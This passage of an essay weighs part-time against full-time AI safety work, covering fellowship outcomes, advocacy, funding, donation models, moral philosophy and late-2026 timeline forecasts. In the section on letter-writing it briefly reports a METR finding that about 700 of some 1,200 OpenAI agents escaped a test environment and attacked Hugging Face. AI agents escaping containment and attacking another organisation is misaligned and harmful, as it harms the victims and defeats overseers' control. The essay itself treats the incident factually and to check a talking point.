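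These figures don't show that full-time training works ten times as well as SPAR. MATS takes about one applicant in 18, while BlueDot's 2022 course offered places to three in four. People who can take 12 weeks away from a job or a degree have already overcome one of the main obstacles to changing career, and many of them would have entered the field without MATS.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two programmes each train 100 people. The first selects strong applicants, and 80 of them find jobs in AI safety, but 70 would have done so without the programme. The second accepts almost anyone, and 25 find such jobs, of whom 10 would have done so anyway. The first programme's success rate is more than three times as high, but it adds 10 people to the field while the second adds 15.

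A fairer test would compare applicants who only just got a place with those who only just missed one. MATS could probably do this, because its mentors rank applicants and it keeps a waiting list.

In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one person who attended the camp in 2021–22 and also took part in MATS said the camp had influenced their decision to go deeper into AI safety. MATS had done more for them, which they thought unsurprising for a full-time, in-person programme. It helps that the same person did both programmes, but this is only one person's impression.

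MATS also asked its alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 who answered the survey, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. If contacts and references account for much of the benefit, a part-time programme with a good mentor could provide some of it in fewer hours.

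An outside study, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, also found that about 80% of fellows worked in AI safety. Clay studied the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. He calls the figure a rough indication. He used AI tools and quick personal judgements to decide who counted, and he covered only people who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. About 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

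Clay also found that 13 people had gone directly between SPAR and MATS, and 9 between AI Safety Camp and MATS, together about a tenth of the 218 MATS alumni he studied. The true share may be higher, because people are less likely to list the easier programmes on LinkedIn. For some newcomers, then, a part-time programme is a step towards a full-time one, which may lead to a job.

Even after a full-time programme, some people don't find a post quickly. Five months after an extended MATS programme in spring 2024, MATS found that 61% of the 36 scholars were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work.

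### Steven Byrnes: a hobby that became a job

Steven Byrnes, a physicist, took up AGI safety in 2019 as his fifth serious long-term hobby. He had a full-time job and two young children, so he read, posted and commented on the discussion site LessWrong in what little free time he had.

He soon wanted more time for the work and looked for a way to get paid for it, but he had high living expenses and didn't want to leave Boston. He thought about joining his colleagues' project on uncertainty in machine learning, which was at least slightly relevant, but dropped the idea and kept writing. He followed one unusual line of thought, lost interest, followed another and taught himself neuroscience along the way. Eventually he had made enough progress to win a grant for full-time independent research.

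In *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* (2022), Byrnes argues that he did far better by starting on AI safety as a hobby than he would have if he had found a post in the field at the start. A paid project has to be both important and something that somebody will pay for straight away, and the project that best meets both conditions is rarely the most important one. A job provides more time, money and colleagues, but a hobby lets people choose better projects because they don't have to please an employer or a grant committee.

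Byrnes had seen this before as a graduate student who hoped to improve solar cells. In his first two laboratories he co-wrote papers that other scientists have cited 1,400 and 500 times, but he thinks those projects could never have led to cheaper or better cells. In his free time he tidied up some optical simulation code and put it online, and people at at least two solar-cell companies now use it.

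A person with an absorbing main job may have less attention left for AI safety than someone who works the same hours at a dull one. When Byrnes worked on laser sensors for self-driving cars, which he cared about a great deal, he thought about them at night and in the shower. When he moved to military navigation software, which interested him less, he thought about AGI safety instead and made faster progress.

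A reader of Byrnes's draft warned that side projects can go on for years without success because nobody expects much of them. A full-time attempt might lead the same people to give up sooner and try something else. Byrnes replied that people should drop a hobby that is going nowhere, since they owe it to nobody. This is sensible, but it is harder to notice that a hobby is failing when no supervisor or funder asks about it. Setting a review date in advance would help.

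His evidence has other weaknesses. Nobody can know what he would have achieved in an AI safety job in 2019. He also mentions others who began in their spare time, including Karnofsky, whose charity club at a hedge fund grew into GiveWell, but he picked them because they succeeded. Most of them, like him, turned the hobby into a job about as soon as they could, so his case supports starting part-time better than staying part-time.

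The compromise he describes is probably less severe now than in 2019. BlueDot, for example, offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave a job to enter the field. Someone with a good but unusual idea has a better chance of getting it funded than Byrnes had, though they still have to persuade a funder.

### The engineer who preferred to quit

One reader of the essay, a software engineer, had tried the same thing and failed. They had worked at a start-up for nearly two years on a decent salary and found they disliked programming. In December 2021 they decided to move into alignment research in their spare time. They talked regularly with a researcher, chose a paper to study and planned to publish a short article extending it.

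They never finished the article. Their job left them little time, and they were tired in the time they had. They had also chosen a paper that wasn't really about AI safety. They thought that at that rate they could go on for a year and produce almost nothing.

So the engineer negotiated a raise, kept their spending low and saved enough to leave. When they wrote, they were about to quit and work on AI safety full-time without funding until somebody paid them or the money ran out. They recommended saving at least three months of living expenses and thought six months should be enough. They still advised others to try AI safety as a hobby first, as long as those people didn't take failure in the evenings as proof that they would fail in a job.

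Byrnes and the engineer both had full-time jobs. When a project at work interested Byrnes less, he could think about AGI safety instead. The engineer disliked programming, but the job was too exhausting for them to benefit in the same way. Byrnes also began with comments and short posts and changed direction freely, while the engineer's whole attempt depended on one article about one paper, which turned out to be the wrong paper. A few smaller tasks would have been less risky and might have shown sooner whether the problem was the subject or tiredness.

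### Wiblin's list for people who can't switch

Wiblin's list of November 2026 rests on the argument that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few of them treat it as a top priority. If they did, he argues, politicians would act because they would fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about.

He says that speaking candidly to friends and colleagues might lead one of them to take a full-time role, and that journalists and officials read social media, so they may notice frequent posts. He thinks representatives take personal letters, calls and visits very seriously. He also suggests correcting popular false claims about AI under the posts that spread them.

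All these activities benefit from having many ordinary people take part. A thousand people who each spend an eight-hour day contacting their representatives work 8,000 hours in total, about as many as four full-time advocates work in a year. The four advocates would probably write better briefings, but they couldn't show a politician that a thousand voters care.

The evidence for the individual suggestions is uneven. Wiblin says somebody is paying for fake accounts that oppose AI regulation, and that he sees them whenever he posts. He doesn't know who is behind them, but thinks they "probably" work. His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a few more posts from concerned people change any official's mind.

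His strongest-sounding evidence comes from surveys of US congressional staff. He writes that over 90% say a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help to sway an undecided member. 80,000 Hours doesn't say in the article who ran the surveys, when, or how many staff answered.

Even if the figure is right, it measures what staff say about influence and can't show whether any votes changed. "Help to sway" could mean a very small influence. Staff spend much of their time answering constituents, and few would want to say in a survey that the letters make no difference. The question also covers only undecided members, and there may be few of them on a subject that divides the parties. Researchers could test the effect directly by choosing at random which offices hear from constituents and then comparing how the members vote.

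So far, public concern about AI has had more effect on elections than on federal law. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash that gave the Democrats large gains in 2026. But in 80,000 Hours' *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing*, he says he doesn't expect strong AI legislation from the new Congress yet, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If a bill is far short of those numbers, winning over one more member won't make it law, though it may help a later bill.

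A letter may still be worth an hour. Wiblin claims that offices hear from almost nobody on most issues. If so, a single thoughtful message could stand out. He advises people to write the message themselves, give their address, say how the issue affects them and make one specific request. Form letters and messages written by AI count for much less.

Letter-writers should also check the facts they borrow. One of Wiblin's suggested talking points is that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company in the summer of 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack on the company, Hugging Face. If a letter uses the figure of 700, which is alarming enough, an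 expert in the politician's office can't dismiss it for getting the number wrong.

Scott Alexander published a similar list in Astral Codex Ten in September 2026, for readers who aren't founders, mathematicians or AI company staff. He too recommends writing to representatives, along with joining a campaign group such as PauseAI, attending a local meetup, and signing up for a march on Washington that will go ahead only if 100,000 people commit. He also suggests small donations to political candidates, some of whom can't accept money from large institutions. Alexander calls his list "boring boilerplate" and says he is still looking for a good answer. Neither he nor Wiblin reports measured results for any of these activities.

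### Tasks that fit a few hours a week

Part-time projects have the best prospects when they are small enough to finish. For software engineers, BlueDot Impact recommends projects of 20 to 40 hours, such as fixing known faults in tools that researchers use, repeating a published experiment with a small change, or repairing the code behind a paper so that others can run it. One engineer, Anthony Duong, spent a few weekends fixing problems in TransformerLens, a tool for studying how language models work internally. BlueDot also advises working in blocks of two to four hours, so that less time is lost getting back into the task, and setting aside at least one full day to write up the result.

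Original research is harder to do part-time. The same guide advises engineers not to worry about producing anything new, since it takes months to learn which questions are worth asking. SPAR and AI Safety Camp avoid this problem by having an experienced person choose the project, so a newcomer can do one part of it in ten hours a week. Byrnes worked without a supervisor, but he already had years of scientific training and spent a long time exploring before anyone paid him.

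Support work can also be done part-time. In 2025, Kairos advertised a contract role running workshops and meeting SPAR participants for at least seven hours a week, at $25 to $45 an hour. It preferred applicants who could attend some meetings during the American working day (Kairos, *SPAR Part-Time Contractor*). BlueDot employs teaching fellows who work from half-time to full-time and each lead several discussion groups.

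The hours a task needs can also change. One person spent three months working full-time on the logistics of BlueDot's 2022 course. BlueDot has since automated most of that work, and running a course now takes about a fifth of one person's time. Kairos, by contrast, has decided that its main programmes have grown large enough to need their own staff.

Between one in twelve and one in three people who take an organised part-time programme seem to go on to work full-time in AI safety. The lower figure is from Kairos's programmes and the higher from BlueDot's 2022 course. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two organisations counted. BlueDot waited about two years and looked for any sign of work motivated by AI safety, while Kairos included recent participants and counted only jobs at certain employers. The share who moved into the field because of a programme is smaller, perhaps 6% for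 the BlueDot course. People who work alone may be even less likely to move into full-time work.

These rates also count only full-time jobs as successes. BlueDot's 123 and Kairos's 80 leave out a teacher who takes a course and then writes about AI risk for ten hours a week over the next decade, although the articles may do more good than some of the jobs.

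## What does a larger commitment cost, and is anyone obliged to bear it?

The rough formula for total value subtracts a cost, c. Most of it is opportunity cost, the value of the best thing the person could have done with the same hours. Only the best alternative counts, because someone who gives ten hours a week to AI safety could have worked overtime and donated the pay, studied for a promotion or slept more, but not all three in the same ten hours.

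Some alternatives are fairly easy to quantify. At roughly $5,000 per life saved, a person who stops donating $60,000 a year to the best global health charities saves about 12 fewer lives a year, or 120 over ten years. The invented AI safety career would save about 4,000 lives in expectation, or about 150 using the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe. If that career lasts ten years, the lower estimate is close to the 120 lives saved by donating, and the charities' results are far more certain.

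Lost career capital (skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make later work more valuable) takes longer to show. 80,000 Hours warns that people at the start of an academic career will probably weaken their chances of an academic job if they move to AI safety. It also warns against counting effort already spent. A surgeon's ten years of training are gone whether or not she leaves, so the opportunity cost of leaving is the operations she would have performed from now on.

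Time with family, health and rest have no market price, and people can't always postpone them. As a person commits more time, each further hour also displaces something more important to them. The first five hours a week might replace television, the next ten exercise, and the ten after that dinner with the children. A person can therefore have good reason to stop at fifteen hours even if the sixteenth would be as productive as the first.

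### Is the field short of money or of people?

Someone who could donate instead of working needs to know whether the field lacks money or workers. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

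Funding has grown much faster than the workforce. The 2025 commitments come to about $320,000 per FTE, using McAleese's count of 1,100 FTE. If the field reached 1,330 FTE in 2026, a single funder's commitments for that year come to about $750,000 per FTE. Commitments can cover several years and pay for computing as well as people, so these figures overstate what is available for salaries. Even so, a general shortage of money is unlikely.

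Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main constraint is a shortage of its own staff. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, one of its grantmakers estimated that a new colleague would direct more than $30 million in their first year. The grantmaker argues that without that colleague, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

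A reader who had chosen grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million. The grantmaker replied that a good organisation may have a funding gap because it wants money from other sources, because its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because nobody has had time to look at it again. So a donor can still find good groups that need money, even though billions of dollars have yet to be granted.

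Much more money may arrive soon. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many of the company's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of this wealth will go to AI safety, since the donors may prefer global health or animal welfare. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

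The OpenAI Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but that sum covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes as well as AI safety (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). In 2024 the foundation paid out about $7.6 million.

These forecasts matter to anyone who plans to earn now and donate later. Coefficient Giving thinks money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. A donor who waits until 2030 may also find that much richer donors have already funded the best projects.

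Coefficient Giving has a separate call for founders of AI safety organisations, *Project Tailwind*. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, first grants run from $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months, and later ones can exceed $200 million. Applicants don't need an organisation to get a first grant, and they can pay themselves competitive salaries. But Coefficient Giving advises anyone who isn't ready to give considerable time over the coming years to consider joining an existing team instead. Someone with only a spare day a week probably couldn't qualify.

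Part-timers may do better with smaller grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists one fund that gives individuals, independent researchers and new projects $5,000 to $200,000, though the fund was in transition.

### Where small donors still matter

Large funders find it hard to pay for political work. American law lets a 501(c)(3) charity do only limited lobbying and bars it from election campaigns, while a 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income, but not gifts to a 501(c)(4). *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a 2026 forum post, argues that there is a gap for individual donors to fill, because most private foundations avoid 501(c)(4) groups and Coefficient Giving worries about its reputation.

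The post contrasts the more than $100 million that industry spent on lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by one leading safety group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the larger figure seems to be the total federal lobbying of eleven technology companies, which also lobby about taxes and competition law.

Readers also pointed out that the post missed several large policy grants because it relied on a search of Coefficient Giving's database for the word "policy". Another reader thought the important division was between research and advocacy, because charities that campaign for stricter AI policy are short of money too. One of the recommended groups, ControlAI, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, so small donors can't give to it.

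The tax rules make a lobbying gift more expensive. If X is the planned gift to a charity, F is 0.5% of the donor's income (which has brought no federal deduction since 2026) and r is the rate at which the donor deducts the rest, the lobbying gift that costs the donor the same is

X − r(X − F)

A donor with an income of $300,000 and a hypothetical tax rate of 32% who plans to give $60,000 to a charity could instead give $41,280 to lobbying at the same after-tax cost. To match the charity gift, each lobbying dollar would have to do about 1.45 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity.

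Small donors are closer to equal with rich ones in election campaigns, because no individual can give a candidate more than $3,500 per election. Anthropic employees had given over $880,000 to campaigns by the end of March 2026 (Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, 2026). In a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, an adviser estimated that gifts to politicians and political committees seem five times as effective as gifts to the best lobbying groups. The adviser doesn't explain the estimate there, and was offering advice to US permanent residents with at least $20,000 to give.

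Outside politics, a donor's best advantage may be knowing somebody. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, TheZvi, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, advises readers to give where they have local knowledge. Other funders have probably already paid for the obvious opportunities, and they may have had a reason for passing over the visible ones that remain. A promising project's lack of funding is not a bad sign if those funders have never heard of it.

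### Working or donating

Suppose a software engineer can donate $60,000 a year, and a typical AI safety employee costs $150,000. The donation would pay for 40% of an employee, so direct work does more good if the engineer would be more than 40% as productive as that employee.

This rule ignores the engineer's own salary. If an organisation pays the engineer $150,000, it can't spend that money on someone else. Let p be the engineer's productivity compared with a typical employee's. Let a be the number of typical employees' worth of work that an extra $150,000 would buy at the group that would get the donation, and let b be the same figure for the engineer's future employer. Working adds p − b and donating adds 0.4a, so working does more good if

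p > 0.4a + b

| Situation | a | b | Working wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer has spare money, and the donation would go to a group that lacks it | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Staff are scarce everywhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Money is scarce everywhere, and good applicants are plentiful | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| The employer has spare money, and the donation would go to an exceptional opportunity | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |

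If the funders are right, the second row describes much of the field in late 2026, and almost anyone who can do useful work should do it. The funders were advertising for applicants when they wrote, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Still, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* makes the specific and believable claim that most of the activities they want to fund attract no promising applications.

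The answer can be different for a junior post with hundreds of applicants. The employer would have paid the next candidate the same salary, so b is close to 1 for that post however much money the field has. An engineer no better than that candidate would do more good by donating to a group that needs money.

High earners face a higher threshold. According to Transformer, AI company staff often earn in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a few earn millions. Someone who can give $300,000 pays for two typical employees, so working directly is better only if p is above 2a + b. But if the job that funds the donation speeds up the development of dangerous AI, that harm has to be subtracted from the donation's value.

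The first engineer could also divide their time between the two jobs. Suppose they take home $150,000, live on $90,000 and give away the rest. In an AI safety job, they would take home $100,000. Working half-time in each job would bring in $125,000, leaving $35,000 to give away. The next table assumes the conditions of the first row above, with a = 1 and b = 0, and gives results in numbers of typical employees.

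| Plan | Value | If p = 0.3 | If p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present job and donate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half-time in each, with half the hours giving half the work | 0.5p + 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| AI safety full-time | p + 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

If half the hours produce half the work, the mixed plan always falls halfway between the other two, so it is never best. If half the hours produce 57% of the work, as with mild diminishing returns and no upkeep, the mixed plan is best when p is between about 0.29 and 0.39. If they produce 46%, because upkeep takes eight hours a week, the mixed plan is never best.

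An engineer who keeps the full-time job and volunteers in the evenings gives the same $60,000 and does some AI safety work as well. This is better than donating alone and uses none of the field's money, but the engineer's sleep, health and family life suffer.

### When a switch fails

All these sums depend on the person getting a useful job. Popular programmes turn away more than nine applicants in ten, and experience doesn't guarantee a place. A reader of the forum post about advocacy had lobbied in Britain for five or six years and had good contacts in government, but had seen only one or two suitable AI safety vacancies in six to twelve months of looking.

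Employers' appeals can make this worse. The reader who questioned Coefficient Giving's need for grantmakers complained that organisations plead for people, thousands of clever readers work hard on their applications, and the organisations then turn them down. He had stopped encouraging his friends to apply. The grantmaker answered that people straight out of university had done well in general roles, and named four. Another reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.

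Rejected applications mostly take time and lower morale, but leaving a job first adds a large financial cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who takes home $100,000 a year resigns, spends nine months studying and applying, and then gives up. Finding a job in the old field takes another three months, and the new job pays 10% less for the next five years. The failed attempt costs $100,000 in the first year and $50,000 over the next five. With a 40% chance of failure, the expected loss is $60,000, as much as the engineer's annual donation. Applying for nine months while still employed would have taken up evenings and weekends but sacrificed very little income.

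A gap does more damage in some careers than in others. A good programmer or editor can usually explain a year away, while a junior academic may lose a place on the path to a permanent post. 80,000 Hours mentions ballet as one of the few careers that are almost impossible to enter at a high level without starting very young, and a dancer who leaves for two years would probably struggle to return. Unpaid leave, where an employer allows it, removes most of this risk.

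People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years may also spend their savings because they think they will never need a pension. If they are wrong, they will find out late and have less to retire on. If savings grow at 4% a year after inflation, someone who spends $100,000 at 40 will have about $267,000 less at 65. They might need the money even if they are right. If AI takes over most paid work but leaves property rights intact, people could live on their savings, and those without any would depend on whatever help the government offers.

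Some of these losses fall on a partner or children who didn't choose the plan.

### Singer's principle

Peter Singer gave the best-known argument that we can have a duty to make large sacrifices for others. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he claims that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. A weaker version requires this only when the sacrifice has no moral significance. In Singer's example, a passer-by ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even though it will ruin their clothes.

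Applied to working time, the weaker version requires us to give up the hours we spend on things that hardly matter. A study guide, *Peter Singer Famine Affluence and Morality*, puts designer clothes at one extreme and giving one's own child a good life at the other. We would have to give up an evening of idle scrolling, but not reading to a child at bedtime. Many uses of time fall in between, but as the guide notes, an argument can be sound even if we sometimes can't tell how to apply it.

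Under the stronger version, people should keep adding hours until another hour would hurt them about as much as it would help others. This could easily take up all the time a person can work without burning out, though they wouldn't have to work so long that they produced less.

Neither version singles out AI safety. Singer told the Associated Press that the new AI fortunes are a once-in-a-lifetime chance to make a difference to extreme poverty.

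The main reply is that the principle demands too much. Shelly Kagan's *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* describes the same worry about consequentialism, the view that we must always do whatever has the best results. That view puts no limit on the sacrifices morality can require, which conflicts with ordinary intuition. But Kagan examines three attempts to justify a limit and finds all of them inadequate (summarized in the essay's abstract).

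AI safety also differs from the pond in how uncertain the benefit is. The passer-by can see the child and knows how to help, whereas an AI safety worker might lower the probability of catastrophe by one in two million, a figure based on guesses. It seems reasonable to doubt that someone must give up a career because of a number that nobody can check. If only expected value matters, though, this uncertainty makes no difference to the duty once the guesses are as good as we can make them.

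### Extra weight for one's own life

One of the attempts that Kagan rejected came from Samuel Scheffler. Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, defends a permission to give one's own interests more weight than other people's. In simplified form, a person may choose something other than the best option if

G ≤ M × C

G is how much more good the best option would do for others, and C is how much more of their own good the person would have to give up for it. M is the weight the person may give their own interests, where 1 means they count the same as anyone else's. If M is 10, the person may refuse to give up one unit of their own good unless others would gain more than ten.

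C can include more than selfish interests. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, notes that the permission covers everything a person naturally wants, including the well-being of someone they love. Having less time to care for a sick parent therefore counts as a cost of working longer hours.

The permission gives little protection if we accept the estimates of AI risk. Suppose that a career change would cost someone the equivalent of two years of good life, and that each life saved is worth forty such years. If the career would save 150 lives in expectation, others would gain 6,000 years, so M would have to be at least 3,000 for the person to be free to refuse. But if M were 3,000, a passer-by could leave the child in the pond whenever the rescue would cost the equivalent of five days of good life, which hardly anyone would accept. If the career would save 4,000 lives,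 M would have to be at least 80,000.

Tim Mulgan objects to Scheffler's version in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) and proposes a permission in which the benefit needed to rule out refusal isn't simply proportional to the cost. A rule of this kind, invented here for illustration, would let people refuse if G ≤ 2,000 × C², where G is the benefit to others and C is the cost to themselves, both in years of good life. The passer-by would have to save the child whether that meant losing five days or fifty. Someone could refuse the career change if it would save 150 lives in expectation, but not if it would save 4,000. This rule fits common intuitions better, but to apply it people still have to know roughly how much good they would do.

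A common objection to Scheffler is that a multiplier M applies equally to failing to help people and to harming them. A person might use it to justify taking a well-paid job that makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, as long as the expected harm to others was less than M times the person's own gain. Most people would want a separate, much stricter rule for that case.

### A fair share

The philosopher Liam Murphy proposed a different limit. He argued that everyone who can help shares the duty to help, so nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part, even when others don't.

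Each person's share of the duty is tiny if it falls on many people. Jurkovic assumed in the main model that the ideal AI safety workforce would be 100,000. If ten million people had suitable skills and divided the work equally, each would owe 1% of a forty-hour week, or 24 minutes. They would waste most of that time catching up on the field, so it would make more sense for 100,000 of them to work full-time and the others to pay. At $150,000 a worker, this would cost $15 billion a year, or $1,500 from each of the ten million. On this view, someone who donates $1,500 a year, or gives a few evenings a month, may already have done all that duty requires.

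In the standard objection to Murphy's principle, you and another passer-by see two children drowning. You save one, which is your share, and the other passer-by walks off. The principle seems to let you leave the second child to drown, although you could easily save them too. A defender could answer that we have special duties towards people in immediate danger in front of us, and that preventing a global catastrophe is more like paying taxes. But if AI catastrophe is near and few people are working to prevent it, the second child seems a better comparison than taxes. Fairness may then give the few people doing the work a complaint against everyone else without permitting them to stop.

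### May someone free to do nothing do half?

Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) raises a puzzle that bears directly on part-time work. Two children are in deadly danger. You can do nothing, save one and lose your arms, or save both and lose your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because losing your arms is a terrible sacrifice, but saving only one seems wrong because you could save both with the same sacrifice. Together these claims seem to imply that someone who isn't going to save both ought to save neither, which is absurd.

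Half-time work can have the same structure if the first half of the commitment requires most of the sacrifice. Suppose someone would have to leave their profession and move to another city for any post in AI safety, and would have little to do on the free days of a half-time post. The figures below are invented, with M = 10 in Scheffler's rule.

| Plan | Good done | Cost to the person | Extra good from full-time work | 10 × extra cost of full-time work | Permitted? |
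|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 140 | Yes |
| Half-time | 50 | 12 | 50 | 20 | No |
| Full-time | 100 | 14 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The rule permits the person to stay at home or work full-time, but forbids them to work half-time. This result depends on the second half requiring little extra sacrifice. If the person would spend the free days with a young child, so that full-time work meant a sacrifice of 20 instead of 14, the rule would permit all three plans. It would also permit evening work by someone who keeps their job and city, because going full-time would require a far larger sacrifice. So the puzzle affects fewer part-timers than it might seem to.

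Horton's own solution depends on what a person is willing to give up. Someone who is unwilling to lose their arms may save neither child, but someone who is willing to lose them to save one child ought to save both. If they won't save both, they should still save one. By the same reasoning, a person who is willing to leave their profession for a half-time post ought to take a full-time one if it requires hardly any more sacrifice. If they refuse, taking the half-time post is still better than doing nothing.

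Theron Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) points out two difficulties with this. If being willing to make a sacrifice creates a duty to make it, nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond their duty. Horton accepts this, but many people would find it hard to believe. The solution also seems to require less of mean people than of generous ones. If two people both keep their arms, only the one who had been willing to lose them would have done wrong.

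Pummer instead rejects Horton's assumption that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to choose the permissible one over the wrong one. In Pummer's test case, you can press one button to save a hundred children, or another to save the same hundred and also keep a further child from losing a foot. Either button will drop you into a pit of burning coals. You may press neither, and pressing the first would be wrong because it lets a child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to say that if you won't save the foot, you ought to let the hundred die.

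So Pummer adds a conditional permission. If you are not going to do the best thing, you may do the next best thing, even though it is wrong to choose it over the best. The person in the table who refuses full-time work may therefore take the half-time post, and nobody should tell them to stay at home instead. The permission removes a reason to discourage people from half-time work, but it is still wrong to choose half-time over full-time work when full-time work would require little more sacrifice.

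The puzzle also applies to how people use the hours they have chosen to give. Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, argue that anyone who is going to give to charity ought to give where the gift will do the most good. One of their principles says that it is wrong to make a sacrifice for some good when the same sacrifice would achieve a greater good. They admit that this is controversial and also offer a weaker version. If the principle holds for time, someone who spends every Saturday on a safety project that helps nobody should move to a more useful one that is just as convenient and enjoyable, even if they had no duty to give up their Saturdays.

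## How should uncertain timelines change the commitment?

Someone who knows how much of their working life they are willing to give to AI safety still has to decide when to give it. That depends on how long the work can still make a difference, and in late 2026 forecasters disagreed by more than twenty years about when AI would reach the milestones that might end that period.

### What forecasters expected at the end of 2026

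Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This roughly means AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

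They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining AI development at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80% of the extra speed came from AI helping with the research. AI's help alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

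Outsiders can't easily check this. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including most of the evidence METR found convincing. Most of the tests also have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google, and that the length of task it can reliably complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published anything as detailed, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied.

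Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) adds that this date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system was 2033 in early 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In July, the site's own list of questions gave a median of October 2032.

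People at AI companies tend to expect AI research to be automated sooner. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in a May 2026 interview with the organisation that Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting to get onto a "treadmill" of AI that improves itself, according to therandomarchivist's blog post *2027*. TheZvi, who doesn't work at an AI company, takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

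| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| TheZvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | Automated AI research | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
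| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Median 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions, and AI could take over research years before it can do most office work cheaply. The two forecasts with the longest timelines are also older than METR's report. Lee points out that some predictions are too vague to use, such as the State of AI Report's "AGI 2027", which doesn't define AGI.

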